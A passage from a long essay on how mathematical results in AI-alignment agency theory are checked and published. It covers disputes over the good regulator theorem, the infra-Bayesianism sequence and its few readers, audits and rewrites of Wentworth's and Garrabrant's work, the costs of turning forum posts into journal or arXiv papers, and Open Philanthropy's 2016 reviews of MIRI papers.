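Other forum writers returned to the problem. One of them, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, wrote *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*. The student asked a friend and a teacher in engineering about the internal model principle, a related idea in control theory. Neither recognised it, though the student admitted the sample was skewed.

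Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the natural-latents lemma, explained the original proof in plain terms in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (November 2024). He liked the theorem as a result about entropy but thought it gave little insight into models. He also repeated an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F and is therefore optimal by the original paper's definition. Wentworth had not known whether his treatment of imperfect information would also work for a regulator that minimises entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a proof for that case.

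Academic researchers have also questioned how widely the 1970 good regulator theorem applies. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model, and take this as a sign that the theorem does not easily generalise. They prove a different version for any agent that can perform a regulation task.

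### How would a reader find out?

| Claim | Who challenged it | Time taken | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems show that agents which do not maximise expected utility risk dominated strategies (2007) | Thornley | About 15 years | Wentworth and Lorell described coherence theorems this way later in 2023 |
| Incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies (2019) | Soares, then Wentworth himself | About 4 years until the retraction | Petersen proved a version of it within months of the retraction |
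| Every good regulator must be a model of its system (1970) | Baez, Wentworth and Harwood, among others | About 50 years | More than 1,700 citations by 2024 |

Authors on the Forum have no standard way to mark a correction. Wentworth and Lorell put notes on their own posts when the natural-latents proof failed, but Thornley corrected his rule in a comment and did not change the post's wording. In his post's appendix, Petersen refers readers to a later paper for most of the proofs and warns that he has not updated most of the post to match it.

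Disputes are harder to mark when the author does not think they have lost. A copy of *Why Not Subagents?* from May 2026 still has the original argument, with no note about Thornley's reply or Petersen's proofs. A reader who praised the pizza example in a later review did not mention them either. However, the page has an automatic list, below the post, of later posts and comments that link to it. Petersen's post is second, after an essay about apologising. The list gives titles, dates and scores, but does not show which entries are corrections.

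Karma doesn't help readers choose between Yudkowsky's post and Thornley's rebuttal, which both have 158 points on the page for LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* tag. The same page lists Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which deals with a simplified setting where each action has one certain result and the agent's values concern only the final state. They stated the setting first, which made it easier to see what their theorem covers. The wider argument continued with *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a May 2026 post that links to Petersen's.

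Readers who find Conant and Ashby's paper on its own have no list of links to follow. An erratum would not suit the paper, because the theorem is true and the problem is how the title and abstract describe it. The Santa Fe Institute's press has included the paper in a collection of foundational work on complexity, with an introduction by James Crutchfield, *Requisite Complexity*, that discusses it in light of later mathematics. This can give readers the context they need, but only if they find the paper in the collection.

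## Who checks a technical sequence that few people can read?

A patient reader can work through Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album and decide whether he is right. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents should learn and make decisions, is much harder to follow. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing it in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They warned that readers could not absorb its "tower of novel concepts" in one sitting. In early 2023, a student who had spent three months on the theory reported Kosoy's view that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence, presumably including Kosoy and Appel themselves.

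### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. The best guarantees for such an agent assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. No real-world agent can rely on this assumption, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents more complicated than it is.

Kosoy and Appel therefore allow a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. The claim that every second bit in a sequence is 0, for instance, tells the agent nothing about the other bits, so it corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions. The agent values each option by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy write this as

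$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

where $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ is the payoff.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It values each ticket at its expected payout in the worst case. A ticket that pays £1 on heads is worth 40p to it, because the probability of heads could be as low as 0.4, and a ticket that pays £1 on tails is worth 30p, because that probability could be as high as 0.7. A Bayesian has to settle on one number, say 0.55, and values the tickets at 55p and 45p. The Bayesian would therefore choose the heads ticket over a certain 50p, while the infra-Bayesian would take the money. The two tickets together pay £1 whatever happens, so the infra-Bayesian values the pair at £1, although it values them separately at only 70p in total.

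Philosophers and statisticians had been reasoning with sets of probabilities for decades, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Much of the new mathematics in the sequence comes from asking how an agent that reasons this way should update on its observations.

### Why the theory is so long

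In their introduction, Appel and Kosoy describe a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two versions it is playing and has no basis for giving them probabilities. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin landed tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

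The agent should say "tails" after tails, since this helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose it plans to do so, and the coin lands heads:

| What the agent says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Heads", counting only what it can still earn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", counting only what it can still earn | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", averaged over the whole game | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
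| "Tails", averaged over the whole game | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent counts only what it can still earn, the two answers look equally bad. Before the coin landed, though, it would have preferred to plan on saying "tails", which guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.25. To stick to that plan, it has to remember how much the tails branch contributed to its expected earnings, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

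Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The result, called an "a-measure", gives a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. After heads, both versions of the game have a scale of 0.5, the chance of heads, and their offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Ordinary probability theory has no such offset, so Kosoy and Appel had to work out new versions of expectations, priors and Bayes' theorem. They did much of this with a more general object, the "sa-measure", which allows negative probabilities in intermediate steps. A reader who wants to check a theorem late in the sequence has to learn all of this first.

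Appel and Kosoy also wanted the agent to cope with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. They added a rule, the "Nirvana trick", that gives the agent an infinite reward if it contradicts the prediction. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore the cases with an infinite reward and consider only those in which the predictor is right, so it takes one box.

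### Eight hours of posts

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* tag gives an estimated reading time and a comment count for each post. These are the main theoretical posts up to the end of 2021:

| Post | Published | Minutes | Comments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* | August 2020 | 14 | 62 |
| *Basic Inframeasure Theory* | August 2020 | 29 | 20 |
| *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* | August 2020 | 39 | 7 |
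| Five proof posts | August 2020 | 153 | 0 |
| *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* | December 2020 | 61 | 1 |
| *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* | March 2021 | 33 | 3 |
| *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* | April 2021 | 63 | 6 |
| *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* | November 2021 | 42 | 24 |
| Two proof posts | November 2021 | 46 | 0 |

The site's estimated reading time for the whole sequence is eight hours, based on a speed at which hardly anyone can read a proof. Posts with harder mathematics have fewer comments, and the seven proof posts have none. Four more proof posts, which Brittany Gelb wrote in 2025 for a newer exposition, also have none. The five proof posts from August 2020 have 8 points each, which a single strong vote from an established user could supply.

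The silence could have innocent explanations. The proof posts are appendices, so readers may have asked their questions under the main posts. Appel and Kosoy also invited readers to work through the sequence together on a chat server, where the two could answer questions privately. Errors may have been found there and corrected in the posts with no public record.

Still, at least one visible slip in the second proof post for Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) has gone unreported in the comments. The paper extends the theory to agents that reason about the physical world from the outside. One step in the proof post needs the difference between $\psi_n(g)$ and $\psi(g)$, but the post has $\psi_n(g)-\psi_n(g)$, which is always zero. The next expression is correct, so the slip is harmless, and a referee might have missed it or left it unmentioned. Elsewhere the post proves the hard part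 of a proposition and leaves the rest for "an interested reader" to work out. Mathematicians often do this, but the omitted part is checked only if some reader works through it.

The absence of reported errors in a proof is more reassuring when somebody is likely to have checked it. Suppose, for illustration, that a long proof has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and that anyone who checks it fully has an 80% chance of finding the error and reporting it in public. If there is a 5% chance that somebody checked, the absence of a report lowers the probability of an error from 30% to about 29%. If there is a 60% chance, it lowers the probability to about 18%. The first case is probably more realistic for a proof that perhaps three people can follow.

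Approval from the wider readership is not much of a check either. One reviewer in the Annual Review called the sequence their favourite agent-foundations work of 2020 "without actually understanding it".

### What co-authors and students found

The best-documented error was found before the sequence existed. Appel had planned to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered earlier posts about "incomplete models", but when the two worked through the details, the mathematics "didn't really work". Kosoy then found a more general theory that did. She came up with almost all the ideas and theorems in the new sequence, and Appel turned her proof sketches into full proofs. Writing out the proofs was a serious check on Kosoy's arguments, but nobody was in the same position to check the details that Appel filled in.

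After that, most outside effort went into explaining the theory. In March 2022, Rogers told a forum of category theorists that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could use (*Infrabayesianism*, 2022). Rogers was sharing an advertisement for a paid job writing teaching material about one of them, infra-Bayesianism. On LessWrong, the advertisement has 130 points and a beginners' video series has 140, compared with 111 for the introduction. In 2023, John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory.

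Someone who explains a technical argument has to reconstruct it and may notice where it fails. David Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) during a research-training programme, and wrote out proofs of known theorems for it. He also constructed examples of how learners fail. In one, every hypothesis the agent considers makes each observation depend only on the agent's latest action. The agent's policy is to take the worse of two actions for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switch permanently to the better one. Long runs of perfect alternation are extremely unlikely under all its hypotheses, so the policy is rated as nearly perfect. In a world where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

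Infra-Bayesianism is supposed to help with this kind of failure. Matolcsi thought it might, but found that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak" so far. Newcomers can learn from this assessment whether the theory does what it was meant to do, which is arguably more useful to them than having the lemmas rechecked. Matolcsi chose not to go deeply into the mathematics, so the assessment doesn't show whether the lemmas are true.

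Thomas Larsen's 2022 exposition included a version of Newcomb's problem on which the theory fails. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the big one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both and leaves the big box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction and earn the infinite reward for doing so. A little randomness in how the predictor fills the box solves the problem, because the agent then has some chance of seeing it full.

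Kosoy later leaned towards the view that an agent should not be expected to succeed in the version without randomness. A learning agent has to drop any hypothesis that rules out what it has just seen, so it cannot keep following a plan that depends on that hypothesis. She suspected that somebody could prove this was unavoidable. The example therefore showed a limit of the theory but did not disprove its theorems.

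One objection did lead to new mathematics. In April 2023, Matolcsi criticised the "monotonicity principle", a consequence of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under this principle, an agent can never consider it bad to run an extra computation, even if that computation is a mind in agony. Two years later, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which drops the principle. Ogren is Kosoy's spouse and reads her drafts for errors, so even this repair came from someone close to the original authors.

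Exercises could test a theory better than expositions do. Appel wrote a set that would let a reader reinvent a good part of the theory. A reader who proves a result without seeing the original proof has confirmed it independently, and one who gets stuck may have found a false claim. But Appel needed people to work through all the exercises, and in a later review of the introduction he said that feedback had been "a bit sparse". He wanted groups to solve them together and was reluctant to just release them as documents. The first part came out in September 2022, and LessWrong's tag lists no second part.

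The introduction now opens with a note advising newcomers to start with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) because the original notation is obsolete. Gelb uses a simpler setting and gives proofs. For one proposition from 2020, Gelb wrote out the original three-stage proof in more detail. Doing so requires understanding every step, so it comes close to what a good referee does, but it covers only a small part of the original 153 minutes.

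### Which parts reached a refereed paper?

Kosoy had already written three papers when Filan (2021) interviewed her about the sequence for a podcast. An earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, used sets of distributions to predict a sequence, but its forecaster took no actions. The Alignment Forum sequence extended the approach to agents that act.

Kosoy returned to papers with *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which she put on arXiv that May and announced on LessWrong as *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and learns from the results. Kosoy allowed each option to have a set of possible distributions. In the acknowledgements, she thanks her academic adviser for stressing the need for examples, one reader for suggestions on two sections, another for solving a technical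 question, and Appel and Ogren for "finding errors". Several people had therefore engaged with the work before most readers saw it, and the acknowledgements record what each of them did. None of the proof posts has a comparable public record.

Appel and Kosoy published the refereed paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. They measure an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it received and the reward it could have guaranteed had it known which hypothesis was true. An agent that averages 0.45 a round over 100 rounds, when it could have guaranteed 0.5, has a regret of 5. For the kind of bandit in the 2024 paper, they prove a bound that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 raises the bound about tenfold, so the regret it allows per round falls to about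 a tenth.

The new bound also grows more slowly with the complexity of the hypotheses. If $Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe them, the 2024 bound grows with $Z^2$ and the new one with $Z$. With 20 dimensions, that factor drops from 400 to 20.

The agent makes its forecasts by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's forecast whenever it disagrees, and the agent sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would eventually hold more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible, so the conflict must be limited. Another bettor profits whenever the market is too optimistic about rewards, which limits that error in the same way.

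Appel and Kosoy wrote the paper for readers who know nothing about infra-Bayesianism. They use the basic idea from 2020, a convex set of distributions valued by its worst member, but their main text leaves out sa-measures, the update rule and the Nirvana trick. Those parts made the sequence so hard to read, and the paper's acceptance at the conference doesn't show whether the old proofs about them are right. The published version is 83 pages long, mostly proofs, so a referee may not have checked every line of the new ones either.

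Aryal and 14 colleagues, mostly participants in a mentoring programme, came closer to testing the original mathematics. They wrote the first working implementation of a-measures and the update rule, and a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement-learning conference accepted their paper. They confirmed that their rule reduces to Bayes' rule when each set contains a single relevant distribution. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities, and it chose correctly in Newcomb's problem.

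This work would probably have exposed a badly broken definition. But the program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, whereas the 2020 theorems are far more general. The program stores only the corners of each set to keep the calculation manageable, and the justification for ignoring the rest comes partly from Appel's work in 2020. The paper therefore depends on part of the theory it might seem to confirm.

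### An outside audit

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, an audit of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the programme that later produced natural latents. They first had to sort through his many posts to find the key results, which they list by post in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. The appendix recommends starting with a post he wrote for people who had read none of the others, although that post leaves out his newer ideas.

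The three then distinguished two claims that are easily confused. The first is that many minds learn to use similar abstractions. The second is that a particular piece of mathematics, based on information repeated in many places, describes those abstractions. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

Chan and Lang wrote out formal proofs of several results that Wentworth had argued more loosely. Chan proved the "telephone theorem", named after the children's game. When information passes through a long chain of intermediaries, only the information that each link passes on perfectly survives in the limit. Lang proved a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Under the original theorem's conditions, a fixed number of summary figures can capture everything that a growing sample reveals only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family. The mean and variance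 do this for a bell curve, for example. Wentworth hoped to show that natural abstractions have the same exponential-family form.

The auditors' main theoretical complaint was that several of Wentworth's key claims lacked support. He basically agreed, and said that in one passage he had overclaimed out of excitement. He had assumed that if some information survives exactly, a few numbers are enough to describe it. A chain of computers that copies a million-bit file without error shows why this doesn't follow, since every bit survives but no short summary can describe the file. Wentworth said that his assumption came from intuitions about physics and was arguably false in general. Both theorems could therefore be correct and still not connect in the way he needed.

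He conceded less about his method. He argued that researchers who don't yet know the right formal definitions should sketch at the level of detail they think they do know. This is reasonable for someone exploring a new subject, but it leaves someone else to work out the exact statements, which in this case took three people and a very long post.

The audit found a gap that comments under separate posts could hardly have found, because it lay between two results rather than inside either proof. The audit was soon out of date, however, because Wentworth and Lorell rebuilt the theory around natural latents. The false lemma about resampling belongs to that newer work, so nobody could have caught it in 2023.

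### A rewrite with new co-authors

Scott Garrabrant posted *Cartesian Frames* on the Forum in 2020 and *Finite Factored Sets* in 2021. A Cartesian frame is a table with an agent's possible choices as rows and the environment's as columns, and each cell contains the resulting world. Garrabrant put arXiv versions of both sequences online in September 2021. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild co-authored the arXiv version of *Cartesian Frames* with him, and he wrote that of *Finite Factored Sets* alone.

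Finite factored sets can be used to work out which variables come before others. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips, and $Z$ records whether they match. Garrabrant defines a variable's history as the smallest set of basic factors needed to determine it. The history of $X$ contains only the first flip, and the history of $Z$ contains both. Since the history of $X$ is part of the history of $Z$, $X$ comes before $Z$.

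If both coins are fair, learning $X$ reveals nothing about $Z$, so the two are statistically independent, but only by coincidence. If the second coin is biased towards heads, learning that the first landed heads makes a match more likely. But $X$ and $Y$ remain independent whatever the biases, because their histories have nothing in common. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables have separate histories exactly when they are independent under every possible choice of biases. He also proved a version for variables that are independent once a third is known.

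In 2024, Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell rebuilt the theory in *Factored space models*, which the Shallow Review lists under natural abstractions. The paper presents the theory as an alternative to causal graphs, the standard diagrams of cause and effect, which work poorly when one variable is an exact function of others, as $Z$ is here. Readers who know causal graphs can therefore compare the main theorem with a classical result about them, whereas readers of the original sequence first had to learn a new way of thinking about time.

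Lang had also worked on the audit of natural abstractions, so he has now checked other people's mathematics both as an auditor and as a co-author. An auditor publishes a list of what is wrong or missing, and the original author has to answer it. Co-authors have a strong reason to look for gaps, since their names will be on the theorem, but they can fix what they find in the new version without telling anyone what was wrong with the old posts. A reader who built on a 2021 post would have to compare it with the 2024 paper to see whether anything important had changed.

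Matolcsi has critiqued infra-Bayesianism and Gelb has rewritten it, but neither covered the whole theory. According to the note that now directs newcomers to Gelb, the original sequence still contains some results that are "not covered anywhere else". Anyone who needs one of those results has to check it themselves in the proof posts from 2020.

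## Why have so few results gone to journals?

Nobody seems to have counted how many agency-theory results researchers have submitted to journals, or how many the journals accepted. Even a careful count would miss most rejections, because journals keep them confidential. By its own count, MIRI released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The 30 theory outputs in the Shallow Review for 2025 include several papers, but the list does not record journal submissions.

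The evidence is a handful of cases in which somebody described what happened. They suggest that the work involved and weak incentives do more than hostile referees to explain why so few results reach journals. Journals and conferences have accepted agency theory when its authors wrote it up as a contribution to an established subject, but that takes months, and people outside universities get little for it.

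### What a paper costs

The best-documented case of turning a forum post into a paper is an essay on why people work on agent foundations. Its author guessed that the post took less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking, and logged another 89 hours turning it into a paper for arXiv. A co-author added between 20 and 60 hours and was surprised that the total was close to 150. The conversion therefore took at least five times as long as writing the post, not counting any revisions a journal's referees might request.

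The co-author thought much of the time was well spent, because it went on extra argument, figures and citations that improved the paper. Adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX did not improve it. Better software could remove only this second kind of work. A member of the LessWrong team once built most of a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, then shelved it.

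Turning another post, which classified the ways a measure can fail once people start to optimise it, into a paper took several people about 100 hours. Other papers cited it seven times in its first year and 50 more times after that, and the co-author who had pushed for the conversion thought the exposure was very worthwhile. Theorems can take much longer. Alex Turner spent several hundred hours in one year generalising his results on power-seeking and rewriting the paper about them.

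These are three cases, all from people who finished. Anyone who gave up after 40 hours is missing from the sample.

### Who gains from publishing?

Unlike university mathematicians, independent researchers whose funders already read the Forum do not need publications to get hired and promoted. Nobody's career at MIRI depended on journal publication. Before 2013, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, a staff member said that if a journal demanded 30 hours of revisions that MIRI did not think improved a paper, MIRI would not bother to publish there. The person he was arguing with knew a graduate student who had just spent hundreds of hours, over a full year, trying to get one paper accepted because the student's career depended on it.

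The same staff member still wanted MIRI to write some papers. Busy scientists use peer review as a filter for what to read, and writing a paper forces an author to be clear and deal with existing literature. But he regarded papers as a way to communicate research that people had mostly done in conversation and on mailing lists.

An academic who worked on AI safety later described trying to persuade people outside universities to publish at machine-learning conferences. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. When the academic pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or desire to write them. The academic concluded that funders should make grants conditional on readable output.

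The academic also suggested, more cynically, that leaving work unpublished protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them. Several people objected that anyone can follow a link to the Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. They thought it much more likely that researchers had decided journal publication was too much work, perhaps overestimating the work because formatting is dull. Their objection is convincing about motives, but a public post can still keep people out if hardly anyone can understand it. This happened with infra-Bayesianism for years, though its authors didn't want it to.

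The most developed defence of not publishing came from an independent researcher who draws on neuroscience. He argued that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve technical progress, or reduce it further if it changed what they chose to work on. He had reached plenty of neuroscientists through blog posts and conversation. Publication in a journal evidently does not guarantee readers. Sometimes he read a refereed paper closely and contacted its author, who told him that he might be the first person to do so apart from the referees and close collaborators.

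One reply was that he had counted only what the author gains and loses. An author does all the work of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only themselves will publish too little. He answered that academics have a distorted incentive of their own, since they are judged on their publication records and so benefit from splitting results into many papers and making each sound more original than it is. Both distortions are real, but the first probably matters more for agency theory, because so few of its authors depend on a publication record, and because a newcomer who wants to use a theorem has to work out the explanation that its author skipped.

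Early-career researchers are an exception, because without a doctorate or a list of papers, they have little to show anyone who does not already follow the Forum.

In 2025 the organisers of *Proceedings of ILIAD* asked alignment researchers what kept them from submitting their best ideas to a journal or conference. The replies under the post were about links to forum discussions and which topics the new venue would accept. Cole Wyeth complained that same summer about slow peer review, but he had already written the paper.

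### Is arXiv an easy compromise?

Academics can find and cite a preprint, and it doesn't have to pass peer review. In 2022 an alignment researcher argued that many Forum posts should be on arXiv for this reason, and that submitting one that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said submission usually took him under 15 minutes.

One researcher saved a post as a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The post was a well-regarded analysis of how a small neural network learns arithmetic. The moderators rejected it, giving the content type as "Blog post". One moderator had apparently liked the research, so readers blamed the formatting. The researcher was paying somebody about $200 to convert the text to LaTeX, but the moderators rejected the typeset version too. Another researcher hired help to turn a long series on brain-like AI into a PDF,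 and put it on a different server after arXiv rejected it without giving a reason.

A commenter who knew the moderators' preferences suggested, as a rule of thumb, that work that took less than 300 hours should probably stay off arXiv. The essay on agent foundations took far less and was accepted, so the moderators do accept some work below that threshold. But the advocates of submitting to arXiv had made it sound easier than it was, and they later added warnings to their argument.

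arXiv's moderation explains little about agency theory in particular. The rejected works were an interpretability study and a series that mixed neuroscience with jokes and informal pictures. A paper made of definitions, theorems and proofs looks much more like what arXiv expects, and Garrabrant, Kosoy, and Wentworth and Lorell have all posted such papers there. First-time authors without a university email address may need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author, which is inconvenient for independent mathematicians who don't know one. The larger limitation is that arXiv's moderators do not check proofs, so a preprint gives other researchers something to cite but doesn't show that the results are correct.

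### What academics and alignment researchers say about each other

According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, some academics find alignment research sloppy. They say alignment researchers reinvent known ideas, ignore earlier literature, avoid the strongest criticism and overrate themselves. Some alignment researchers find academia unacceptably slow and incremental. They accuse academics of caring about credentials, avoiding the hard problems and being unwilling to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers thought many of these charges were substantially true but often misdirected.

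A former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong called it an "insane slowdown" to wait for peer review when comments were available. Another person disliked academic publishing just as much but had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers. Some of the researchers had never heard of the author and assumed that journals must have had reasons to reject the work. Others could not connect the argument to any code or mathematics, so they could not tell whether it was wrong.

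A researcher who treats arXiv as his main venue complained that discussion of MIRI-style work on the Forum rewarded people much more for explaining what was wrong with somebody else's approach than for proposing a useful one. He compared the participants to crabs in a bucket and said that scientists and engineers try harder to build on one another's results.

The reviews of this work that have become public are specific. They would probably be vaguer if academics had rejected it mainly because of who wrote it.

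### A theorem that suited a logic journal

The ILIAD organisers think that abstract alignment research lacks a good publication venue partly because conferences favour near-term problems and experiments. They accept that there are good reasons for this preference, since researchers now have capable models to test ideas on. But agency theory overlaps with several older subjects that have their own venues.

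*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it also proves $P$.

Löb's theorem can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let $P$ be the statement that both cooperate. If $P$ had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so $P$ would be true. This argument can be carried out within the formal system, so by Löb's theorem $P$ has a proof in that system, and both programs cooperate.

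Real programs cannot search through proofs of unlimited length, and it was not obvious that the argument would still hold with a limit. Critch proved a version that allows for limited memory and processing speed, and used it to show that bounded agents can still cooperate in this way. His scheme does not depend on how the opponent's code is written, whereas earlier schemes required a program to check that its opponent's code was the same as its own, so a trivial difference could make them fail.

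The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work in 2019, three years after the preprint, according to the reference list of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The new title put the "Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem" before the cooperation result, which is the order a logician would care about. A referee could judge the theorem as logic without deciding whether it would help anyone build a safe AI. The same list includes a 2014 paper on proof-based cooperation from a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference, and related work on program equilibria published in *Theory and Decision*.

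Work from other parts of the field has appeared in similar venues. Appel and Kosoy presented infra-Bayesian results at a learning-theory conference. In 2017, some of MIRI's work on uncertainty about mathematics appeared at TARK, a conference on reasoning about knowledge that draws logicians, economists and computer scientists. In each case an existing community could evaluate the result by its own standards, but no such community exists for a post that mainly proposes a new definition of agency.

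### What outside experts said about MIRI's papers in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found its research hard to judge. MIRI sent five recent papers or results. Few journal submissions get as much attention as Open Philanthropy gave this work. It asked four technical advisers to assess the work and commissioned reviews from seven computer-science professors and a graduate student. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

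Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the external reports on the three finished papers. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the best received, and a conference on theorem proving had already published it. It implemented a way for a proof checker to reason about a copy of itself, which could reason about a further copy, and so on for as many layers as its set theory assumptions allowed. The outside reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted two gaps between the paper and its motivation. It gave no example of a program that used the method to update itself safely, and Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a working proof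 checker inside the logic.

The other two papers dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements. Someone who has not calculated a very distant digit of $\pi$ should give each possible value a probability of about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because the definition of $\pi$ determines the digit, so each value must have a probability of 0 or 1.

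*Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning probabilities that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The theorems seemed correct to one reviewer, who saw no reason to care about these particular properties. The algorithm's running time grew as an exponential of an exponential, and anyone who stopped it early could not tell how close its answer was to the final one. The other reviewer wanted a natural example in which this method gave reasonable probabilities and older ones did not. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about running time, because the best existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

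The most serious criticism concerned *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which studied how to learn from answers that arrive later and later. One reviewer found several problems in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depended. In one step, the proof took a bound that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a random number. A die shows the difference, since someone who names a number before the roll has a one in six chance of being right, but someone who names it after seeing the roll can be right every time. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and suggested proving the bound separately for every fixed time, then using the fact that the random time must be one of them.

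The reviewer also questioned whether the paper's sequence of random quantities had the independence properties the proof needed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications of these properties, which MIRI added to the arXiv version. Soares did not mention the random number in his reply.

A hired expert found gaps in a preprint's central proof within months, and the authors responded publicly. The natural-latents lemma got this kind of scrutiny only because two people happened to want a better constant.

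The reviews were less reliable about other things. One reviewer said that the existing theory of learning with delays would have been enough for the paper, and that the paper misdescribed some of that theory. The second thought the setting was so new that there was no earlier work to build on. The first also asked why the researchers had not tried a standard algorithm that averages several forecasters, giving more weight to those that have done well. Soares answered that an example in the paper's third section was designed to defeat that method. He granted that MIRI's notation had been stranger than necessary, because its researchers "aren't natives to this subfield".

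Open Philanthropy summed up MIRI's work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-proving paper as a notable exception. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had expected poor reviews. Soares had put the chance that outside reviewers would call *Asymptotic Convergence* good at 8%, and the chance for *Inductive Coherence* at 20%. He found neither paper compelling alone, but was interested in the conflict between them, since the obvious way to respect logical relations interfered with learning statistical patterns, and vice versa. Trying to combine the two led to logical induction, a more general theory that was still unpublished at the time of the reviews. Soares later said he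 might have sent Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem if he had been choosing papers for technical difficulty.

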